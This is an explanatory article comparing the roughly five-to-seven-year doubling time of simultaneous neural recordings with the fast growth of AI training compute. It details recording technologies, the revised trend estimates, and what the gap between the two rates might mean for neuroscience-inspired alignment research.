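# How fast neural recording grows compared with AI training compute, and what the gap means for alignment

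## Neural recording, training compute and doubling times

Neural recording is the measurement of activity in individual nerve cells, or neurons, in a living brain. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Both have grown exponentially, but compute has grown much faster. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons recorded at the same time had doubled about every seven years over the previous five decades. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of frontier language models, the largest or most capable of their day, has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. At those rates, compute doubles about sixteen times in the time the neuron count takes to double once.

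The comparison matters to people who hope that neuroscience will help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. If that help depends on recording very large numbers of neurons, it may come too late for the AI systems it was meant to help align. How serious this concern is depends on how reliable the two growth rates are and on whether alignment research needs such recordings.

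AI safety researchers look to brains because humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they can cooperate. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of how neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note that people also cope with situations far from their past experience and grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words. These abilities come partly from the brain's structure and how it learns, so a researcher who understood the mechanisms might be able to build them into a machine. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans also fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, so they propose copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to model other minds, instead of a whole person. But copying the mechanism behind cooperation requires knowing which mechanism it is, whereas a faithful copy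 of an entire brain might in principle work without anyone understanding it.

### What a recording picks up

A neuron maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage, and when it passes a threshold, the cell produces a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre and usually triggers the release of chemicals onto other neurons. A neuron's spikes are similar in shape, so most of the information is in their number and timing.

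Spikes are often sparse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of efforts to model whole brains in computers, gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in the human cortex and hippocampus, and averages of 10 to 20 or more for some cortical neurons during tasks. Some sensory neurons in flies exceed 200 per second. Not all neurons spike. Biologists think that only a few neurons in the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* do, and that others, such as its motor neurons, signal through smooth rises and falls in voltage.

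Electrophysiology, the older recording method, uses electrodes, which are fine conductors placed in the tissue beside the cells. When a nearby neuron spikes, charged particles cross its membrane and briefly change the voltage in the surrounding fluid. A single wire can detect these changes up to about 140 micrometres away, according to the review *From End to End*. Many neurons lie within that distance, so the wire picks up a mixture of spikes from several cells, on top of slower waves from the population around them. Researchers filter out the slow waves and then use spike sorting software to group the remaining spikes by their shape and by the electrodes on which they appear. If the sorting works, each group contains the spikes of one neuron.

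So an electrically recorded neuron is inferred from a mixed signal. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) reports that the field has no consensus on how to do spike sorting, and that sorting favours cells with large or frequent spikes. A nearly silent neuron can therefore sit right next to an electrode and never be counted.

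Calcium imaging works with light. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, and researchers can alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows more brightly in the presence of calcium. A microscope then films the cells. Because each cell body appears at its own place in the picture, one film can cover thousands of neurons without anyone having to untangle a mixed electrical signal. The price is speed. The glow rises and fades much more slowly than the spike behind it, and the films often run at only 1 to 30 frames per second, so several spikes in quick succession can blur into one brightening. (Voltage imaging, a newer method, uses proteins whose glow follows the membrane voltage itself, fast enough to show single spikes.)

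A neuron recorded with an electrode and one recorded with calcium imaging are rather different units, although researchers count each as "one neuron". The seven-year doubling time applies to electrode recordings. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which continues the 2011 survey as a running list, covers electrophysiology from about 1950, when recording with several electrodes began.

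### Why the neurons have to be recorded together

A large dataset may consist of many much smaller recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a collection from the Allen Institute in Seattle with more than 200,000 sorted units (putative neurons) from 81 mice. Each recording of this type captured hundreds of units, or perhaps a few thousand. The seven-year figure concerns this smaller number, the neurons that one experiment records simultaneously in one brain.

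For some questions, it hardly matters whether neurons are recorded simultaneously or one after another. For example, a neuron in the visual cortex responds to stripes at different angles in the same way whether or not an electrode is recording its neighbours, so measuring a thousand neurons in sequence gives as good a tally as measuring them all at once. Urai and colleagues concede that sequential work could in principle have produced some of the findings credited to large-scale recording.

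Recording neurons one at a time can hide fluctuations they share. Suppose two neurons each fire 15 spikes per trial when an animal is alert and 5 when it is drowsy. Someone who records the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without knowing the animal's state, finds two noisy cells that average 10 spikes and can't tell whether they vary together. If both are recorded in the same trials, their counts are high together or low together. Urai and colleagues describe this effect with real internal states such as engagement, which produce large swings in activity across many neurons at once. The swings would have looked like random noise to an experimenter recording one cell at a time.

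The effect also limits how much one can learn by averaging. If N neurons each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With independent neurons (ρ = 0), this falls towards zero as N grows. With a correlation of 0.1, it never falls below a tenth of σ², however many neurons contribute. Estimating how much two cells correlate beyond what the stimulus explains requires recording both in the same trials. Doubling the number of neurons recorded simultaneously roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 for 100 neurons to 19,900 for 200.

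Even averaging over a joint recording can hide a pattern. In a monkey experiment that Urai and colleagues discuss, the activity of neurons in a visual area and in the prefrontal cortex drifted together over a session, and the drift predicted how impulsive the animal's decisions would be. Different neurons drifted in different directions, so the researchers could find the common signal only by analysing many of them jointly.

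An experimenter who records neurons on different days can also lose the order in which they fire. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, contains place cells, each of which tends to fire when an animal is at a particular spot. After the animal has run along a path, the cells for that path may fire again in sequence, forwards or backwards, with gaps of tens of milliseconds. Neuroscientists call this replay and think it helps to consolidate memories. Replay has no external starting signal that the experimenter could use to line up recordings from different days.

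### Training compute as a measure of AI progress

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the training data or earn a high score. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, which researchers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run, excluding those performed when people use the finished model. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

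Training compute is a rough measure of AI progress because performance has tended to rise with it. Epoch AI reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better results. Compute is also convenient to track over many years because its unit, the operation, stays the same, whereas a fixed set of test questions stops distinguishing between models once they all answer nearly everything correctly.

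Training compute is only an input, and a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. Five times the compute also does not mean a model that is five times as capable. Since September 2024, the leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, while compute has grown exponentially. The linear shape is limited evidence of how capability grows, because the size of a point on such an index is a matter of convention. The number of neurons recorded is likewise an input to the study of brains, and understanding need not double when that number does.

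### The growth formula and the size of brains

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time D is the stretch in which that factor is two. If the quantity starts at N₀, then after a time t it is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D).

Suppose a laboratory can record 100 neurons today and the doubling time D is seven years. It could record 200 neurons in seven years and 800 in twenty-one years, after three doublings. For ten years, the formula gives 100 × 2^(10/7), or about 269. A seven-year doubling time amounts to growth of roughly 10 percent a year.

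Rearranged, the formula yields the doubling time from two measurements:

D = t × ln 2 / ln(N(t)/N₀).

Epoch AI states its trend as fivefold growth per year, which is equivalent to a doubling time of 5.2 months (t = 12 months, ratio = 5).

Small differences in D have large effects over long periods. Over fifty years, a quantity grows about 141-fold if it doubles every seven years and about 322-fold if it doubles every six. The formula also holds D constant, so anyone who uses it to extrapolate is assuming that the doubling time won't change.

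Whether a given number of recorded neurons is large depends on how many neurons the animal has. The counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column, calculated from those counts, shows how many doublings it takes to get from one neuron to the animal's total.

| Animal | Neurons | Doublings from one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 8.2 |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 16.6 |
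| Adult fruit fly, brain only | about 130,000 to 140,000 | 17 |
| Adult mouse | 63 to 70 million | 26 |
| Human | 86 billion | 36.3 |

The worm's figure counts the neurons in the entire body of a hermaphrodite, the form usually studied in laboratories. Males have about 80 more. In the fly, including the nerve cord, which has some of the functions of a spinal cord, brings the total to around 166,000. The zebrafish figure is for larvae a few days old, which are transparent and therefore easy to image under a microscope. An adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons.

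On this scale, going from a mouse brain to a human brain takes about ten doublings, or about seventy years at a constant seven years per doubling. Recording every neuron in the cerebral cortex alone would save only about 2.4 doublings, or seventeen years. The cortex has about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the human brain, while 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement.

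## How the seven-year figure was estimated and revised

The rate of one doubling every seven years comes from a short statistics paper by Stevenson and Kording. They surveyed 56 studies from five decades, starting with the single-electrode experiments of the 1950s, and noted how many neurons each recorded at once. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, explains that they plotted the largest counts of each era on a logarithmic scale. The points fell roughly along a straight line, whose slope gave a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years. Later writers usually round this to seven.

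Exponential growth always makes a straight line on such a plot. Taking logarithms to base two of the growth formula gives

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/D,

so the logarithm of the neuron count rises by 1/D every year. For D = 7.4, that is 0.135 doublings a year. The usual way to find the slope, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. Because these are distances between logarithms, missing a study by a factor of two costs the same whether it recorded 4 neurons or 4,000.

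With a margin of 0.4 years, total growth over fifty years could be anywhere from 85-fold to 141-fold. The margin reflects only the uncertainty in the slope, assuming that a straight line is the right shape and that these were the right studies to include. Later analysts questioned both assumptions, and most of their estimates fall well outside the margin.

Stevenson and Kording also forecast that, if the trend continued, physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within some fifteen years, or by about 2026. At 7.4 years per doubling, that implies a trend value of roughly 250 neurons in 2011.

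### The problem the 2011 paper addressed

Stevenson and Kording used the growth rate mainly to argue that if neuron counts keep rising exponentially, neuroscientists should choose analysis methods that can make use of the extra neurons. They tested this by examining how well different models could predict one neuron's spikes as the number of neurons recorded alongside it grew.

The traditional way to model neurons is to fit a separate tuning curve to each one, describing how its firing rate depends on something outside the brain, such as the angle of a stripe or the direction of an arm movement. Recording more neurons doesn't make these models more accurate, because each cell has its own curve. In an interaction model, a neuron's chance of firing also depends on the activity of the other recorded neurons. In data from both motor and visual cortex, the accuracy of interaction models rose roughly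 with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded.

Accuracy improves slowly, with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded. Each doubling adds the same fixed amount, so going from 100 neurons to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. With a doubling time of 7.4 years, exponential growth in recording would raise accuracy by that amount once every 7.4 years. Musacchio adds the paper's caveat that the logarithmic pattern appeared in recordings that captured only a tiny share of the relevant cells. Once a recording includes most of a neuron's inputs, accuracy should level off.

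Interaction models also become harder to fit as the number of neurons grows. If every neuron can influence every other, a model of 100 neurons has 9,900 possible influences to estimate, and a model of 1,000 has 999,000. Stevenson and Kording therefore pointed to methods that assume a few hidden factors drive the whole population, which leaves far fewer quantities to estimate. Musacchio considers this part of the paper close to a roadmap for the following decade of computational neuroscience.

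For this purpose, it made little difference whether the doubling time was six years or eight, because recordings would soon outgrow methods designed for single cells in either case. The exact figure matters much more when forecasting when neuroscience will reach a particular neuron count.

### Later estimates

Stevenson later revised his estimate to about six years, although the introduction to his lab's tracking page still gives about seven. In 2021, Urai and colleagues plotted newer recordings alongside the original 56 studies. They extended the 2011 line to the present without refitting it, and concluded that the prediction had held.

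The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault fitted new curves to the electrode recordings in that dataset and published the results on his blog, xcorr. A curve with a constant growth rate gave a doubling time of 4.5 years, and one that let growth speed up gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Mineault concluded that seven years was far too long. Stevenson replied with a re-analysis that used slightly different models and gave doubling times between 4.5 and 5.6 years. These were longer than most of Mineault's estimates but shorter than any Stevenson had published before.

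Three years later, Mineault and colleagues searched the literature more systematically. They collected the 44,000 neuroscience abstracts that had appeared on the preprint server bioRxiv by September 2024 and had a language model, GPT-4o, select those likely to report large recordings. It picked 513 papers and extracted the neuron counts from their full texts, and Mineault then corrected the results by hand. After merging them with the earlier lists and removing duplicates and smaller recordings, the team had 151 papers on electrodes and imaging. For electrode recordings after 1990, the doubling time came out at 5.2 years, plus or minus 0.2. (Imaging counts, which they fitted separately, have grown much faster.)

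The last column of the table converts each doubling time into the years that a tenfold increase would take at that rate.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Doubling time (years) | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 56 studies since the 1950s | Straight line through the logarithms of the counts | 7.4 ± 0.4 | 25 |
| Stevenson's later update | The 2011 survey with newer studies added | Update of the 2011 estimate | about 6 | 20 |
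| Mineault on xcorr, 2021 | Electrode recordings in the dataset of Urai and colleagues | Poisson regression with a constant growth rate | 4.5 | 15 |
| Mineault on xcorr, 2021 | The same | Double-exponential curve, in which growth speeds up | 3.6 in 2021 (95% interval 3.5 to 3.7) | 12, or fewer if growth keeps speeding up |
| Stevenson's reply to Mineault | Re-analysis of the same question | Slightly different models | 4.5 to 5.6 | 15 to 19 |
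| Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | Electrode recordings after 1990, from a collection of 151 papers that also covers imaging | Bayesian straight-line fit to the logarithms of the counts | 5.2 ± 0.2 | 17 |

### Why similar data give different answers

Part of the difference comes from the starting date. Suppose, for illustration, that neuron counts doubled every ten years from 1950 to 1990 and every five years from 1990 to 2020. That makes ten doublings in seventy years, four before 1990 and six after, so the average doubling time is seven years if measured from 1950 and five if measured from 1990. Both averages are correct, but only the five-year figure describes the pace at the end of the period.

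In *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, Meshulam and Bialek (2024) recount that several groups were recording pairs of neurons in the 1960s, but that systematic efforts to record many at once began only in the 1980s. A trend line that starts in the 1950s averages those slow decades with the faster ones that followed. Stevenson Lab's page mentions a simultaneous recording from a frog's nerve in 1929, and starting the line there would probably lengthen the doubling time further.

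The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Mineault's 4.5-year figure came from Poisson regression, a technique for counts, which assumes that a count with an expected value of μ typically misses that value by about √μ. A typical miss is 2 neurons, or half the prediction, when the curve predicts 4, and about 32, or 3 percent, when it predicts 1,000. A large recording that lies far from the curve therefore counts heavily against it. When a curve predicts half the neurons that a study recorded, the penalty is 250 times greater for a study of 1,000 neurons than for a study of 4, whereas the straight-line fit to logarithms penalises both equally.

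The largest recordings are also mostly recent, so Poisson regression in effect fits recent years more closely than early ones. Mineault points out that this shortens the estimated doubling time if growth has been speeding up. That emphasis may even be an advantage for estimating the present pace. But the regression's assumption about scatter fits these data badly, because the number of neurons a study records depends heavily on how many probes the researchers inserted, and two laboratories can easily differ severalfold in the same year. Mineault found similar excess scatter in the imaging data and switched to a model that allows more variation there. If his double-exponential curve for electrodes kept the Poisson assumption, its interval of 3.5 to 3.7 years is probably much too narrow.

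Unlike the other curves, the double-exponential has a doubling time that can itself shrink. Mineault tried it after another neuroscientist, Matteo Carandini, asked why progress should follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot, given that some technologies, such as computation per dollar over more than a century, have sped up in the long run. The curve fitted the data visibly better than the constant-rate version. However, a more flexible curve should fit somewhat better anyway, and small changes in its bend greatly change long forecasts. Mineault's version projects that the average recording will reach a million neurons by 2045. At a fixed doubling time of 3.6 years, counts would grow only about a hundredfold between 2021 and 2045, so reaching a million would require starting from 10,000 neurons. Electrode recordings had not reached that level, so the projection depends on growth continuing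 to speed up.

The 2024 estimate of 5.2 years is compatible with the estimate of 3.6 years because the first is an average over more than three decades and the second is the rate at a single moment on a rising curve. The 2024 data come from a machine search for recent literature but from hand-compiled lists for earlier decades, because bioRxiv opened only in 2013. If the machine search found large recordings that a person would have missed, the fitted line is too steep.

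Meshulam and Bialek don't see a change of pace in the same plot by Urai and colleagues. They write that progress over the last decade kept essentially to the 7.4-year doubling time. Over ten years, the number of neurons recorded grows about 2.5-fold at a doubling time of 7.4 years and about 4.7-fold at 4.5 years. These outcomes differ by less than a factor of two, while individual studies in any one year differ by much more, so a single decade of data isn't enough to tell the two rates apart by eye.

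About five years seems the most defensible figure for the period since 1990. Mineault and colleagues estimated it with the conventional straight-line method, which isn't biased toward large recordings, and it falls within the range Stevenson found independently. The 7.4-year figure still fairly describes the whole period from the 1950s to 2011, but it is probably too slow for forecasts.

### The trend in published studies and the trend in records

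A record is the largest number of neurons anyone has recorded by a given date. It can never fall, and it jumps when one team does something exceptional. Each fitted line runs through the middle of the published studies, so the record at any date is usually well above it.

The doubling times describe the middle of the leading group, which is ahead of most laboratories and behind the record, because both datasets were selected for large recordings. Stevenson and Kording plotted the largest counts of each era. Mineault and colleagues followed a rule they credit to Stevenson's work and excluded any paper if at least ten earlier papers had reported more neurons. This rule excludes a new study of 80 neurons if ten older studies recorded more, even if the new study is typical of current practice.

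A forecast that treats the current record as the trend can be many years too early. If the record is four times the fitted line, the line needs two doublings to reach it, which takes about fifteen years at the 2011 rate and about ten at the 2024 rate.

A similar problem affects a forecast by Mineault and colleagues, who expect electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to be commonplace in 2035. At 5.2 years per doubling, their trend implies about 2,300 neurons in 2024, but Meshulam and Bialek that year described recordings of about 1,000 cells as almost routine. The forecast comes from a 2024 fit that excluded small recordings, so it is more plausible for ambitious studies than for everyday ones.

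A doubling time can be calculated from records alone, but it is unreliable. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrode recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons to several thousand since 2008. If that means from 300 to 3,000 over seventeen years, the doubling time is 5.1 years. Growth from 300 to 5,000 would make it 4.2 years, and growth from 200 to 5,000 would make it 3.7. With only two points, the result depends heavily on how one reads "a few" and "several". A line fitted through dozens of studies is much less sensitive to any one of them.

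### What Neuropixels probes changed

For most of the period, engineers found ways to put more recording sites into the brain. An important step was the tetrode, a bundle of four sites placed close together. Each nearby neuron produces a slightly different signal at each site, which makes the cells easier to tell apart. Polytrodes extended the idea to columns of 8 to 64 sites. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* attributes the growth in neuron counts largely to such hardware and reports that spike sorting software had not improved at the same pace.

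Wiring eventually limited how many recording sites a probe could use. The Simons Foundation (2021) explains that each site on a conventional silicon probe had its own wire, which carried the signal to a separate chip to be amplified and digitized, and only so many wires fitted on a probe. Large recordings were possible but needed bulky equipment. Physics World's *Silicon probe measures hundreds of neurons in moving animals* describes an earlier experiment that recorded 300 neurons with sixteen shanks, the thin needles that carry the sites. The experiment's electronics were too large for long-term use in moving animals.

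Neuropixels probes removed this obstacle by combining the recording sites and the digitising electronics in one piece of silicon. Janelia's *New Neuropixels probes can record activity in large brains* (2023) dates the first release to 2017. That version was 10 millimetres long, carried hundreds of electrodes and could record hundreds of neurons at once in a small animal. Urai and colleagues credit the probes with considerably speeding up growth in the number of cells recorded electrically.

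A Neuropixels probe has more recording sites than it can read at one time. The version for monkeys and other large animals, presented in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025), has 4,416 sites along a 45-millimetre shank, of which the experimenter selects 384 to read at a time. Switching to other sites halfway through a session adds neurons to the session's total without raising the number recorded simultaneously. Only the simultaneous number belongs on the trend line, but press accounts and abstracts don't always distinguish it from the session total.

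Later versions of the probe have several shanks on a single base. Each shank records only nearby neurons, so spreading the sites over several shanks gives access to more tissue within the same brain region. In the survey by Mineault and colleagues, nine of the ten largest electrode recordings used multi-shank Neuropixels. This reliance on one family of devices complicates the evidence that growth is speeding up. The probes may have brought a one-time jump after 2017, which could easily look like a lasting change of pace in a curve fitted in 2021. It's also possible that each new version brings a similar gain, in which case the faster rate may continue. The estimates so far can't distinguish between these possibilities.

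The largest electrode recordings now contain several thousand neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' review from autumn 2025. In February 2026, Musacchio described simultaneous recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons as routine, taking Neuropixels and optical methods together. Neither names a record-holding experiment. The 2025 paper on the monkey probe also describes recording from thousands of neurons simultaneously with one or more probes. On these figures, the forecast of 1,000 neurons by about 2026 came true early, at least for well-equipped laboratories.

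Other recent work raises the count in different ways. *Ultra-high-density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (2025) describes a probe whose much smaller, more tightly packed sites detect cells that earlier probes missed. The redesign more than doubled the number of neurons recorded in the visual cortex of mice, a gain that would take seven years on the 2011 trend. Better detection can't keep producing such gains indefinitely, because a given piece of tissue contains a limited number of cells. *Multi-Shank 1024 Channels Active SiNAPS Probe for Large Multi-Regional Topographical Electrophysiological Mapping* (2025) describes a 1,024-channel alternative to Neuropixels that covers the whole hippocampal circuit of a mouse and parts of the cortex and thalamus.

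### A regularity in past data

Stevenson and Kording compared their trend to Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, now usually said to happen every two years. The comparison applies to the exponential shape of the growth, not its speed. Over fifty years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33 million-fold, while one that doubles every 7.4 years grows about 108-fold.

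Moore's law and its counterpart in neuroscience both describe progress that engineers made by repeatedly solving new problems. No known principle of physics or biology sets the doubling time for recorded neurons. Stevenson and Kording attributed the growth to several advances, including better electrode fabrication, denser wiring and faster data storage. Most of these came from outside neuroscience, and any of them could stall or speed up. Stevenson and Kording also named obstacles inside the brain, including the tissue that each electrode displaces. They acknowledged that extending the trend to every neuron in a human brain looked absurd, but added that similar extrapolations in computing had once looked absurd too.

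Going from recording 1,000 neurons to recording all 86 billion in the human brain takes about 26 doublings. That would take 195 years at 7.4 years per doubling, 137 years at 5.2 and 95 years at 3.6. A statistical fit to seven decades or less of past recordings cannot justify assuming that the trend will continue for another nine decades or more.

Caltech quotes Kording as saying that people are pleased with Moore's law but that "everyone in neuroscience wants to see Stevenson's law die", because progress at that rate is so slow compared with the size of the human brain. His *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), published the same year as the survey, looked beyond electrodes. It argued that tools from molecular biology might advance even faster than computer speeds and eventually make interpreting data, rather than obtaining it, the main difficulty. Mineault and colleagues believe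 that a well-funded, concerted effort could bring the doubling time for electrodes down to two years, the pace of Moore's law, though no estimate so far comes close to that.

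## Optical imaging and what a neuron count leaves out

Doubling times of five to seven years apply only to electrodes. Microscopes that film glowing cells have long recorded far more neurons than electrodes have. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) put electrode arrays at about 250 neurons and optical microscopy at about 100,000, or 400 times as many. But the microscope was much slower, working on a timescale of 1.25 seconds, while the electrodes followed changes of less than a millisecond.

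### How fast imaging counts have grown

When Urai and colleagues updated Stevenson and Kording's plot in 2021, they added a second set of points for optical recordings. These points rose faster than the 7.4-year line, but Urai and colleagues didn't calculate by how much. Mineault fitted the optical points on xcorr and got a doubling time of a little under two years. He warned that the figure could "swing wildly" as more data came in. He also had to set the amount of scatter in his model by hand, because the fit didn't converge otherwise.

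In a larger survey published in 2024, Mineault and colleagues estimated that imaging counts have doubled every 1.6 ± 0.2 years since 1990. That is growth of 54 percent a year, or tenfold in a little over five years. Electrode counts take seven years to double on the original trend, and imaging counts would grow about 21-fold in that time. Over a decade, the 0.2-year margin means imaging counts could grow anywhere from 47-fold to 141-fold.

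Mineault attributes the difference to makers of phones, fibre-optic networks and laser rangefinders, whose demand for good light sensors has made those sensors cheap. Another, simpler reason is probably that an electrode site picks up only nearby cells, so recording more neurons requires more sites, whereas a microscope can sweep the same beam of light over as many cells as time allows.

The largest imaging recordings have grown more slowly than the fitted line. They went from 100,000 neurons in 2013 to 1.07 million in 2021, which implies a doubling time of 2.3 years, although this estimate is weak because it rests on two points. Neuron counts in published studies can grow faster than the record for a while as more laboratories catch up with the leaders, but not indefinitely.

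### How light beads microscopy reached a million neurons

In the 2021 recording, Demas, Manley and colleagues filmed 1,065,289 neurons in the cortex of one mouse with a technique they call light beads microscopy (*High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*).

The technique builds on two-photon microscopy, the standard way to film neurons below the surface of the brain. A laser sends very short pulses of infrared light into the tissue, and the fluorescent protein in the neurons glows only if it absorbs two photons, or particles of light, almost at once. In practice this happens only where the beam is focused, so any glow must come from that spot, even if the tissue scatters the light on its way out. The microscope builds an image by sweeping the focus across the brain. To film a volume, it normally repeats the sweep at one depth after another, and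 every extra depth increases the time between measurements of each cell.

Light beads microscopy covers all the depths in one sweep:

1. The laser fires 4.7 million pulses a second, one about every 213 nanoseconds. The lasers in most two-photon microscopes fire about 80 million, which leaves room for at most two separate measurements between pulses.
2. Each pulse enters a loop of mirrors. On every round trip, which takes 13.8 nanoseconds, one mirror lets about 8 percent of the remaining light out towards the brain and sends the rest round again. Fifteen copies of the pulse emerge in this way, and each comes to a focus slightly higher in the tissue than the one before.
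3. A second loop holds back part of the light for another 6.7 nanoseconds, which turns the 15 copies into 30. They hit the brain as a column of 30 spots, the "beads", about 16 micrometres apart.
4. The protein glows for 6 to 7 nanoseconds after each hit, so most of the light from one bead has faded when the next arrives. The arrival time of the light at the detector therefore shows which depth it came from.
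5. The column sweeps sideways over the cortex and takes a measurement about every 5 micrometres. Demas and colleagues had tested wider spacings and found that their software then began to miss or misidentify cells.

The 30 beads fill about 201 of the 213 nanoseconds between pulses, so the method wastes almost no time and takes 141 million measurements a second. The 8 percent leak also serves to make the first copy out of the loop the strongest. That copy goes to the deepest spot, which needs the most light because more tissue scatters the beam on the way.

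An experimenter can use those 141 million measurements in different ways. The last column of the table shows the number of neurons multiplied by the number of times per second the microscope imaged each one.

| Volume filmed (millimetres) | Spacing of measurements (micrometres) | Neurons | Films of the volume per second | Neuron samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 × 0.5 | 2.8 | 70,275 | 6.7 | 0.47 million |
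| 3 × 5 × 0.5 | about 5 | 207,030 | 4.7 | 0.97 million |
| 5.4 × 6 × 0.5 | about 5 | 1,065,289 | 2.2 | 2.3 million |

Between the second and third rows, the volume roughly doubles and the speed roughly halves, as expected from a fixed budget, but the number of neurons rises fivefold. Imaged neurons, like electrically recorded ones, are partly inferred. The software looks for patches of the right size whose brightness changes together, then discards those that don't stand out enough from the noise. The number of cells that pass this test probably depends on the animal and the recording quality as well as the volume.

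The million-neuron recording lasted nine minutes. It covered both hemispheres of the cortex to a depth of about 600 micrometres and captured 1.5 to 1.7 percent of the neurons in a mouse brain. Only the mouse's glutamatergic neurons, which excite other neurons, carried the glowing protein, so the recording left out the inhibitory neurons in the same tissue.

No larger recording seems to have followed. Manley, Demas and colleagues again imaged about one million neurons for *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024), and Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* called that recording unprecedented. The April 2025 review *Multiphoton Neurophotonics* still gives about a million as the upper end.

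### The forecast of 10 million neurons by 2035

Alongside their forecast of 10,000-neuron electrode recordings, Mineault and colleagues predict that calcium imaging "should reach" 10 million neurons in 2035 if current trends continue. The numbers fit only if this describes a typical study, though the wording could also describe a record. Going from 1.07 million neurons to 10 million takes 3.2 doublings, or 5.2 years at 1.6 years each, so a record that had kept to the trend since August 2021 would reach 10 million around the end of 2026, about nine years before the forecast date.

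A trend that reaches 10 million neurons in 2035 would have been at about 85,000 in 2024, when the record was already twelve times higher. The forecast therefore extends the line through the middle of the published studies, as does its forecast for electrodes.

Two recent demonstrations of new microscopes fall far below the trend line. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo*, from December 2025, reports 14,005 neurons, and *Ultra-wide-field, deep, adaptive two-photon microscopy for multi-scale neuronal imaging*, from April 2026, reports 10,026. Mineault and colleagues would probably have excluded both under their rule against smaller recordings.

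The forecast's weak point is that the record has stayed near one million neurons for about five years, while the trend would have multiplied it almost ninefold. Typical studies can't overtake the record, so reaching 10 million by 2035 requires the largest recordings to start growing again. Mineault and colleagues think this might not happen, because they expect researchers to work on cleaner signals instead of higher counts as imaging gets closer to covering whole brains.

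### What the higher count costs

The largest loss is of timing information. Demas and colleagues modelled the glow of the calcium protein with a rise time of 200 milliseconds and a decay time of 550. In the million-neuron recording, the microscope imaged each cell once every 455 milliseconds. Three spikes within 30 milliseconds would look nearly the same in such a recording as three within 100. Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging also misses isolated spikes in many types of neuron.

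Slow sampling also loosens the meaning of "simultaneously", because two neurons in the same frame may have been sampled almost half a second apart. The beads reach every depth within a fraction of a microsecond, but the column takes 455 milliseconds to sweep the whole area. Some published totals aren't simultaneous even in this loose sense. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes responses from an estimated 75,909 neurons in one mouse, but the researchers pooled them from 14 scans over several days, an average of about 5,400 neurons per scan.

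A neuron count also leaves out noise. Demas and colleagues estimate that their detector received about 400 photons per measurement. Photons arrive at random, so a count of 400 typically varies by about 20 (the square root of 400), or 5 percent, even if the neuron does nothing. With a quarter of the light, the random variation doubles to 10 percent, and small changes in calcium become harder to see. A microscope that visits more cells, or visits the same cells more often, has less time to collect light from each. The experimenter can turn up the laser, but only as far as the brain tolerates. The million-neuron experiments used up to 450 milliwatts, and Demas and colleagues examined stained tissue afterwards to check for heat damage.

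Meshulam and Bialek describe the same trade-off among speed, number of neurons, clarity of signal and total light. They report that recordings of 100,000 to a million neurons currently run at fewer than 10 frames per second. A method they take from astrophysics can ease the trade-off by locating the neurons precisely and aiming light only at them, so the microscope doesn't waste time or photons on the gaps.

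The 1.6-year doubling time doesn't account for noise. Mineault and colleagues point out that the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly constant for electrodes but varies widely in imaging, partly because some microscopes collect much more out-of-focus light than others. Two imaging recordings with the same neuron count can therefore contain very different amounts of usable data.

Depth also trades off against neuron count. The FACED 2.0 microscope imaged neurons about 750 micrometres down, in the deepest layer of the mouse's visual cortex, at 2.7 volumes per second. But it covered only about one square millimetre of cortex, compared with 32 for the million-neuron recording. The wide-field microscope from 2026 detected its 10,026 neurons across 16 square millimetres, all at a single depth of 190 micrometres.

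### A thousand fast neurons or a million slow ones

The research question determines whether it is more useful to record a thousand neurons at spike resolution or a million sampled twice a second. Electrodes suit the study of hippocampal replay because the cells fire tens of milliseconds apart. Imaging at 2.2 frames per second might show that the cells were active around the same moment, but it would lose their order.

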